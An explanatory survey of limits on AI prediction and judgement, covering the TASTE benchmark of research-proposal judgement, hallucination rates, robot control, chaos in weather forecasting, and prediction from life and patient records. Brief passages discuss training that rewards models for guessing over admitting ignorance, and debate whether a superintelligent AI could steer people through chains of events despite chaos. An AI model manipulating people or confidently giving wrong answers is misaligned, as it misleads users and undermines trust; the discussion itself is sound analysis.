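*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. The proposals are about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

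Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and narrowly. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

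Noisy labels explain only part of the gap. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 77% agreement implies that q is about 87%. A perfect judge would therefore match about 87% of the labels, well above 60%. That figure would be higher if the filtering left labels more accurate than a typical researcher's score.

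Some of the rest comes from models' bias in judging how well a proposal fitted the short prompt it answered. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on this fit, but the models often judged it anyway. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall agreement was 60%, so it agreed with only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs, much worse than guessing. Removing the prompt improved models' results on those pairs by 17 points.

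More computation consistently helped only one model, Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, a gain barely larger than the margin of error. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and they often picked up crude patterns from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it, so the labels may reflect first impressions more than research judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing predictions with experimental results, and on that test the best model beat the experts. The two tests cover different research, but the contrast suggests that missing feedback is a large part of the difficulty. Running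 the experiments supplies that feedback but takes far more resources than asking for an opinion.

A model's score also depends on how readily it criticises. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With the standard prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised all of the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74% of the sound proposals and 56% of the unsound ones. The average of the two rates rose from 53% to 65%, so the model could detect some flaws that it had let pass with the standard prompt.

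### Knowing when not to answer

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or guess. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (both 2026).

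The rate leaves out how much a model knows. A hypothetical model that knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives 177 wrong answers. A second model that knows 500 and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest gives 20. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the first model is more useful, with a net score of 523 against 480, but if a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the second is better, with 460 against 346.

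More training compute can give a model more facts, so that it has to guess less often, but it does not by itself teach the model to decline when it should. The way developers score answers in training probably matters more. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and declining is worth nothing, so training rewards guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing beats declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A program can apply either rule wherever the right answer is known. Developers therefore have the data and feedback they need, and the large differences between leading models suggest that they have made different choices. A low rate of wrong answers does not prove good judgment, however, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

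Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used its own measure to put the rate for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at 4.2% when it first posted the launch announcement and at 2% a few hours later.

### Controlling a robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes, keeps the notes and code it wrote, and then tries ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

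Success rates on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Every model walked to the goal in every navigation episode, and Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Those four tasks accounted for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The models failed because they struggled to grip and place awkward objects, and rarely because they couldn't work out what to do.

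Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that someone has already trained. Such controllers learn from examples of movement, which are far scarcer than pages of text. With more examples, robots have already learned some tasks that seemed to need better hardware. Robots with only cameras learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter from additional video demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the test recalls thinking that both tasks would require a sense of force.

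General improvements in language models seem to help too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Progress on precision tasks was too small to measure throughout that year, then sped up. Playground, which sells evaluations to robot developers, now ranks two language models above every system built for robots.

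Tests on real robots show the same pattern. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports results from the robotics company XDOF, which had models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model was also the first to unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts, so their average success rate was probably below about 2%, but no one could have predicted from those failures that the next model would succeed.

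## Weather and other chaotic systems

Better models have removed many apparent limits on what AI can do, but no model can remove the limit set by chaos, the rapid growth of small errors. Weather is the best-studied chaotic system, partly because physicists know the equations that govern it. Nobody knows such equations for elections or stock markets.

### How quickly a forecast goes wrong

Suppose that errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, so that a starting error becomes e^(λt) times as large after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives

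usable time = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / starting error)

Mathematicians call λ the Lyapunov exponent and 1/λ the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecast then stays within the tolerated error for 6.6 days if the starting error is one tenth of that limit, and for 13.3 days if it is one hundredth. Each further tenfold reduction in the starting error adds 6.6 days.

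Compute does not appear in this formula, but it can help by making the model more accurate and by combining scattered observations into a better estimate of the starting state. Once the model adds almost no error of its own and the estimate uses all the information in the observations, more compute does not extend the forecast.

If forecast errors grew exponentially at a fixed rate, better instruments could extend the forecast indefinitely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a stronger limit. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to storms as wide as a continent, and the small ones change faster. An error in the small motions soon ruins the forecast of those motions, then spreads to larger ones. Suppose measuring the largest weather systems accurately gives 5 days of useful forecast, measuring those half as wide adds 2.5 days, and the next size down adds 1.25.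 The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … approaches 10 days but never passes it, however fine the measurements.

Whether such a series has a finite sum depends on how much energy the small motions carry. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size of a motion halves, and let the energy at each wavenumber be proportional to k^(−p). The time a motion takes to change is then proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). With p = 3, each halving of size adds the same amount of time, so there is no finite limit. With p = 5/3, each halving adds 0.63 times as much as the one before, and the total is 2.7 times the first step. Selz and Craig (2026) point out in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that p in the real atmosphere changes from about 3 to about 5/3 at sizes below roughly 400 km. In Lorenz's theory, then, these smaller motions make the limit finite.

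### Two weeks for mid-latitude weather

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated how far ahead such weather can be predicted. They used the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physical model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide. From each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016, they ran two groups of ten forecasts. The starting states in the first group differed by as much as the real uncertainty about that day's weather, and those in the second by a tenth as much. Forecasts in the first group differed from each other as much as randomly chosen weather states do after 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 to 15 days.

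The errors in the second group took only 3 to 4 days to grow tenfold, to today's level of uncertainty, and another 10 to 12 days to grow by nearly the same factor again. Under exponential growth, the two stages would have been about equally long, apart from some slowing as errors approached their maximum. Because small errors grow faster, a tenfold better measurement extends the forecast by 3 to 5 days instead of 10.

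The errors closely fitted an equation that Lorenz had proposed in a simpler form:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, and α is the rate of ordinary exponential growth. The term β represents errors that keep arriving from small motions such as thunderclouds, even when ε is zero. The last factor stops the growth at the maximum. The ratio β/α acts as a minimum starting error, because reducing the real starting error far below it barely reduces later errors. The table shows an invented example in which errors double every two days and β/α is 1% of the tolerated error. It omits the last factor for simplicity.

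| Starting error, as a share of the tolerated error | Usable days, exponential growth only | Usable days, with errors from small motions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| 0.01% | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| 0 | no limit | 13.3 |

Small weather features become unpredictable first. Zhang and colleagues estimate that features under 200 km across are predictable for less than 3 days and those under 1,000 km for less than 10 days. Errors grew similarly in a single pair of runs of an American model with 3 km cells.

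Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stays above 0.6. By that standard, the best forecasts at the time of the study were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier, and still had room to improve.

The experiment compared a model with itself, so the estimate is only as accurate as the model's simulation of error growth. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods in a published comment, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to it. Selz and Craig later found a similar limit of 12 to 13 days with ICON, a German physical model, although the figure depends on how much error a user tolerates.

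### What AI weather models gain from data and compute

Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physical models on many common measures. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this advantage extends to forecasts 10 days ahead. Once trained, the AI models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the physical models.

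Some of the advantage comes from how forecasts are scored. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecaster who picks one town has an average total squared error of 1. One who predicts a half-strength storm in both towns has an error of only 0.5, even though that outcome can't happen. Many AI models average over possible outcomes in this way, and their forecasts tend to be too smooth and to understate extreme wind and rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite a study in which physical models did better on record-breaking extremes.

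More training data can greatly improve weather models. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* that ten times the data cut the loss of one model, Aurora, by a factor of up to 3.2. The 2020 scaling law for language models implies that the same increase would cut their loss by only about 20%, although the comparison is loose because a language model's loss includes a large part that no training can remove. With compute held fixed, using more data improved weather models more than making them larger. But another 360 years of detailed weather records don't exist, so developers who want ten times the data have to add other sources, such as the simulations and old forecasts that Aurora's developers already use.

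Subramanian, Nigmetov and Morozov trained one simple model design with many combinations of model size, data and compute for *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026). Performance followed predictable trends, and extending them suggested possible limits. As with the fitted floors for language models, these limits could come from the method or the data rather than the atmosphere.

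Even a large reduction in error extends a useful weather forecast by only a few days. If every error in a forecast were 3.2 times smaller and errors doubled every two days, the forecast would stay useful for 3.4 days longer. Gaining another 3.4 days would require reducing the errors by the same factor again, and as the starting errors shrank, errors from small-scale motions would make each further gain smaller.

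### Do AI models reproduce the butterfly effect?

Meteorologists use "butterfly effect" for the very rapid growth of tiny errors that puts a finite limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that the AI model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this effect. Tiny changes to the starting state grew much more slowly than in physical models, so anyone who relied on the AI model would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the changes were as large as today's uncertainty about the starting state, the AI model and the physical models largely agreed.

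Their 2026 study extended the test to six AI models, changing the starting conditions by 0.1% of today's uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly in rainy areas. No AI model reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it vanished when the researchers switched from graphics processors to ordinary ones. Model size made little difference across a range from about 31 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

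Selz and Craig think the training data is responsible. The recorded starting states contain errors as large as today's uncertainty, so a model cannot learn from this data what happens to differences a thousand times smaller.

Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. In all four, errors spread from small to large scales as expected. There is less evidence about early growth at small scales, because at about 400 km three of the models began with differences already near their maximum, which left no room for rapid growth. In the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, the initial differences were less than a tenth as large, but they still did not grow rapidly.

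Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that leaving small, fast motions out of the training data causes both the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of identical design on different parts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on all the data reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error. The networks trained only on slow variables learn the average influence of the fast ones without tracking them, so errors in the fast variables don't spoil their forecasts.

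Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It uses separate networks to forecast the weather 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. Forecasts made with the 24-hour network alone stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour network alone, but the 1-hour network came closer to reproducing the butterfly effect. This test is harder to interpret than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and can add error at each one.

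The missing butterfly effect does little harm to everyday forecasts. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors are still so large that the effect hardly matters by comparison. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it becomes the main source of forecast error only when the starting uncertainty is about a tenth of today's. Its absence matters more to researchers who want to use an AI model to find out how far ahead anyone could predict the weather.

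### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used an AI model in this way. They ran a small version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast from the recorded weather on a given day and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. After repeating this many times, they extended the comparison by three days and continued.

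They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. When they used the following 14 days of weather, the error at day 10 fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they used 32 days of weather and more precise arithmetic, and those runs stayed useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days.

These runs are not forecasts, because finding the starting state for, say, 1 March requires knowing the weather for the rest of the month. Reusing old corrections would not solve this, because most of each correction was specific to its date. Adding the average correction to every starting state cut the error by only 1% to 2%.

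If errors double every two days, a change at the start grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, so tiny adjustments made in hindsight can redirect the model's path weeks later and cancel some of its own errors. Two results suggest that this happened. First, longer periods required finer adjustments than ordinary arithmetic could represent, so the 32-day runs needed more precision. Second, the adjusted states helped other models less. After four days, they had cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, partly because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted numbers.

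The experiment still shows that current estimates of the starting state contain errors worth correcting, because the adjusted states also improved forecasts in a model that was not used to choose them. It also shows that a model that leaves out small motions can follow the real atmosphere for about a month if it begins from a suitable state. The starting state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather the forecast had to match, so it could not simply have stored that weather.

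Vonich and Hakim conclude that errors in small motions may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, which would put the limit of weather prediction well beyond two weeks. They trace the two-week figure to a 1966 study of an early model in which errors doubled every five days. They also note that Lorenz later accepted criticism that his 1969 model left out important processes. More recent experiments with physical models put the limit at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

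However, for any starting state that leads to the right weather, there may be countless others that no instrument could distinguish from it but that lead to different weather. The predictability limit depends on whether a forecaster could tell these states apart in advance, which the experiment does not test. A better test would choose starting states using only earlier observations and check whether the forecasts stay accurate for longer. Selz and Craig consider physical models more reliable for studying the predictability limit.

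### Models trained on many chaotic systems

Simpler chaotic systems leave more room for improvement. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 systems, each described by a few equations. The best methods were large general-purpose networks, whose forecasts stayed accurate for about 14 Lyapunov times on average. Researchers had typically managed about 5 before such networks came into wide use, and the target in a 1991 competition was about 1.

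This is consistent with the formula. An error grows about 1.2 million-fold in 14 Lyapunov times, so the starting error must have been less than a millionth of the tolerated error. That is possible with data calculated from exact equations, but rarely with real measurements. If the starting error is 1% of the tolerated error, even a perfect model can forecast only 4.6 Lyapunov times ahead.

The best methods' accuracy on a system was only weakly related to its Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how chaotic the system is. Gilpin concluded from this that model size and data limited these methods more than chaos did. More compute can still help in that situation. When data or compute was scarce, methods with some built-in knowledge of physics did better.

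Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, trained one network on about 20,000 chaotic systems, which they created by altering and combining 129 known ones. The network has 21 million parameters, but it beat general forecasting models of up to 200 million parameters on thousands of systems that were not in its training data.

The variety of training data mattered as well as the quantity. Lai and colleagues kept the total amount of data the same but varied the number of systems it came from, between about 156 systems with 128 runs each and about 20,000 with one run each. Error on unseen systems fell as the number of training systems rose. A model learns more about a familiar system from extra runs of it, but apparently learns less about how chaotic systems behave in general than it would from new systems.

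A forecast that can no longer follow a system's path can still describe the system's typical behaviour. Panda matched the mix of fast and slow oscillations almost as well in forecasts seven times longer than the shortest ones tested as it did in the shortest. It got worse at matching how often the system visits different states, and over long enough periods its forecasts drifted towards the average.

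### Does chaos limit any intelligence?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue that even an AI with unlimited computing power would face firm limits, because quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurements. In a chaotic system, that tiny uncertainty can grow, sometimes very quickly, until it affects things people can see. After that point, intelligence cannot improve the prediction, because the necessary information was never available.

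*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to this line of argument, quotes an estimate that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. At that rate, an uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres, would grow to more than 2 centimetres after 12 hits.

One reply is that an AI could still outsmart people even though chaos limits prediction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter suggests that people would ask a very capable AI for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A pinball player can keep the ball in play by watching it and using the flippers at the right moment, without knowing where it will be 12 hits later. Similarly, if errors double every two days, someone who observes and corrects a system daily has to undo only about 41% growth each time. This works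 only if the person can observe the system often enough and can change it.

The two sides disagree more about which goals require a long, exact forecast than about the mathematics. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow. If some of those events are chaotic, no AI could plan the whole chain in advance, but an AI that could watch the results and speak again would not need such a plan.

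AI Impacts suggests that chaos also makes some aspects of human brains unpredictable. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that nobody should expect to forecast one person's exact thoughts days ahead anyway.

Many plans need only averages, which can be predicted much further ahead than the system's exact path. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a particular town on a given day next year, but the town's rainfall records show roughly how many wet days to expect. An engineer designing a flood barrier needs to know how often the river reaches a certain height, not the date of the next flood.

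## Predicting lives, illnesses and proteins from incomplete data

Unlike the weather, a child's school career or a patient's health follows no known equations, and the available records may omit what determines the outcome. When predictions from such records stop improving, the cause may be missing information, too few examples or a poor method.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran a contest to see how well anyone could predict life outcomes from data on 4,242 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children between the child's birth and age 9, collecting 12,942 variables per family. Contestants had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grades and grit, the household's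 material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the other half.

The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect entry has an R² of 1, and predicting the average for every family gives an R² of 0. The best scores among 160 teams were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, which leaves about 80% of the squared error unexplained, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which leaves about 95%. For grades and material hardship, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the teams had predicted the average. For the other outcomes, it was about 2.5% smaller.

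The best entries did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert, and many did worse. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9.

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. Suppose 6% of families face eviction, and a model identifies a high-risk group, made up of a tenth of all families, whose risk is 20%, while the rest have a risk of 4.4%. The model's R² is only 0.04, but a charity that offered help to the high-risk group would reach a third of the families facing eviction. However, four in five of the families in that group would not face eviction.

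The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and mostly failed on the same families. Averaging the predictions hardly helped. This suggests that the data limited accuracy, but does not show whether the data lacked information or just included too few families.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these two possibilities. They divide the expected squared error exactly into two parts:

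- **Irreducible error** is the average squared difference between a child's outcome and the mean outcome of all children with identical records.
- **Learning error** is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and that mean.

Suppose two children have identical records, but one has a grade average of 2.0 and the other 4.0. The best prediction for both is 3.0. A model that predicts 3.2 has an average squared error of 1.04, of which 1.00 is irreducible and 0.04 is learning error, the only part that more compute can reduce.

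The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing from the records. They deliberately included many families whose child had much better or worse grades than the contest's best model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades. The table shows three of the cases, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data missed |
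|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and relatives gave her family a home |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the lowest answer on the survey could express |

Charles's trouble began after the last survey at age 9, so no survey up to that age could have recorded it. Lola already had helpers by then, but nobody had asked about them. For Hennessey, the survey included the right question but too few answer options. All three gaps create irreducible error, but better surveys could close only the last two.

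The interviews cannot show how much each kind of gap contributes. People can usually find a reason for bad grades afterwards, and some children in the same circumstances may have done well. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Learning error probably mattered too, because the teams had grades for only 2,121 children. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Adding children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, since there would be more numbers to estimate from the same children. The contest varied neither, so its R² of 0.2 is a limit for this data set and the methods of 2017. The true limit for the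 same variables may be higher.

### From thousands of lives to millions

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used far more cases. Its model, life2vec, learned from Danish registers covering about 6 million people, with dated records of jobs, income, addresses and medical diagnoses from 2008 to 2015. The model used the same kind of network as a language model and treated each life as a sequence of events.

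One test was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years. The score was a form of correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than older methods, which implies that the best of them scored about 0.37. Squaring 0.41 gives a rough equivalent of R², about 0.17, which is close to the contest's best result for grades. The comparison is loose because the outcomes differ and life2vec's score includes a correction for people who emigrated from Denmark or disappeared from the records.

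In the second test, life2vec predicted answers to four questions about extraversion. It did better than an older type of network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that much of life2vec's versatility comes from the data set. The mortality results support this, since the older networks did nearly as well with the same records and did not improve when the researchers made them larger. The researchers did not test the six outcomes from the American contest, so the study does not show that more cases would have made those outcomes predictable.

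A language model can also bring outside knowledge to a small data set. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) further trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. The model was given a history cut off at a random point and had to predict the next event and the person's age when it happened.

| Measure | LifeSentence | Best older method |
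|---|---|---|
| Right event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Right event and right age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Average timing error when the event is right | 1.15 years | 1.78 years |

The language model was much better at predicting when the next event would happen but only slightly better at predicting what it would be. Some of the timing may be easy to learn from general knowledge, because apprenticeships, military service and retirement follow fixed schedules. The next event also often happens soon, and Lundberg and colleagues expect short-range predictions to be easier. When Liu and colleagues tested predictions of when a particular later event would happen, the average error was 4.2 years. The small gain in predicting the event itself suggests that several next events are often plausible given a person's history, though a better method could still narrow them down.

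### How far an online post spreads

Even someone who knows everything about a post may not be able to predict how popular it will become, because each reader's decision to share it changes who sees it next. Lundberg and colleagues cite *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) as an example of research that derives exact limits on how well a specified process can be predicted.

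A simple invented example shows how low such a limit can be. Suppose each reader of an appealing post brings in 0.9 new readers on average, and each reader of a dull one brings in 0.8, with the number varying at random (a Poisson distribution). Appealing posts then get 10 readers on average and dull ones 5. But 41% of appealing posts never get beyond their first reader, while a few reach hundreds. If half of all posts are appealing, a forecaster who knows which posts are appealing can predict readership with an R² of only about 0.01.

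Watching the post spread improves the prediction much more than studying it beforehand. If the first reader of an appealing post has brought in five others, the expected total rises from 10 to 51. The example treats sharing as pure chance, but real people share posts for reasons, so a low R² on a real network could come from not knowing those reasons. A model of the process gives a firm limit on accuracy only if its assumptions about chance are right.

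### Models of patient records

Health systems hold millions of patient histories, so researchers can vary the amount of data as well as the model. In *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 million to 982 million parameters on records from a Boston hospital to predict the next event in a patient's record. They estimated the risk that a discharged patient would return within 30 days by generating 20 possible continuations of the record and counting how many included a new admission.

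The usual score for such predictions is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. For readmission, the AUC rose from 0.68 with 1 million parameters to 0.74 with 9 million, then stayed between 0.739 and 0.747 up to 256 million. The AUC for predicting death in intensive care also levelled off.

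Zhang and colleagues blame a shortage of data. They had 267 million training tokens, but their fitted scaling law implied that any model above 28 million parameters needed more than 10 billion. The larger models began to memorise the training records and got worse at predicting new ones, so the researchers had to stop training early.

A much larger study supports this explanation. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained three models called Comet on the records of 118 million patients. The largest had 1 billion parameters and took about 200 times as much compute as the smallest. Its AUC for readmission was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best model built for that task alone. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because their patients differ. But Comet's readmission predictions kept improving with model size well beyond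 the point where the Boston results levelled off, so the Boston plateau was not a limit on how well readmission can be predicted.

Comet improved with size on most of 78 tasks, though it did not always beat specialised models.

| Prediction | Effect of a larger Comet model | Largest Comet against the best specialised model, by AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Complications of type 2 diabetes | improved | better on most |
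| Heart disease and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol | improved | worse on all |
| Sudden worsening of five chronic conditions | improved | better on four |
| First diagnosis of six diseases | improved on most | better on one |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | improved | better |

The weak results on first diagnoses may be partly due to too little inference compute. Each disease affected less than 1.5% of patients, and Comet estimated each patient's risk from 60 simulated futures. If a patient has a 1% risk, there is a 55% chance that the disease appears in none of the 60, which makes the estimated risk zero. More simulations improved results on these tasks, although the gains on the three groups of tasks tested began to flatten at about 64 simulations.

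Comet's predictions of acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, were hardly better than chance until the date of diagnosis. It flagged many patients with cancer, chronic viral hepatitis or alcoholic liver disease much earlier, because slow diseases leave traces in the record that a sudden attack may not. But some of these early flags may reflect doctors' own suspicions, since any tests they had ordered would already appear in the record. To find out whether pancreatitis is unpredictable or its early signs just aren't recorded, researchers would have to add measurements, such as more frequent blood tests, and see whether Comet could then predict it earlier.

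Data may soon limit even models of this size. Comet worked best with about 1,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. The largest model therefore trained on the same records 11 or 12 times, and one with ten times the parameters would need more than 100 passes. The full database covers about 300 million people, less than three times as many as the researchers used.

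The best balance between model size and data remains uncertain. With ten times the compute, Waxler and colleagues would increase both by a factor of about 3.3, while *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) found that the model should grow by a factor of 2.2 and the data by a factor of 4.9. Model size may also matter less for some kinds of medical data. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), which studies models that read recordings of the heart's electrical activity, cites a comparison in which models with a few million parameters matched or beat much larger ones.

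### Protein models that get worse as they grow

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns from natural proteins to predict the amino acid at each position. Researchers use it to predict the effect of a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

score = ln p(mutant amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

A strongly negative score means the mutation is probably harmful. Researchers compare the scores with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the mutations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

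*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 154 such experiments. In the ESM2 family, which ranges from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, larger models had a lower training loss and gave natural proteins higher probabilities. But the model with 650 million parameters predicted mutation effects better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. In two other families, performance also peaked well below the largest size. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also found that performance peaked at 650 million parameters on 94 human proteins.

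For the human protein PTEN, the smallest and largest ESM2 models both predict the effects of mutations poorly. About a fifth of the mutations are harmful in experiments, but the smallest model gives nearly all mutations a score close to zero, and the largest gives most of them a strongly negative score. A model with 150 million parameters best separates the harmful mutations from the rest. Its scores have a correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth, compared with less than 0.3 for the smallest and largest models.

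This happens partly because the probabilities of the 20 amino acids at a position must add up to one. In the invented example below, mutations are harmful at position A and harmless at position B, and each model divides the probability it doesn't assign to the original amino acid equally among the other 19.

| Model | Probability of original at A | Probability of original at B | Score for mutations at A | Score for mutations at B | Difference |
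|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.15 | −4.3 | −1.2 | 3.1 |
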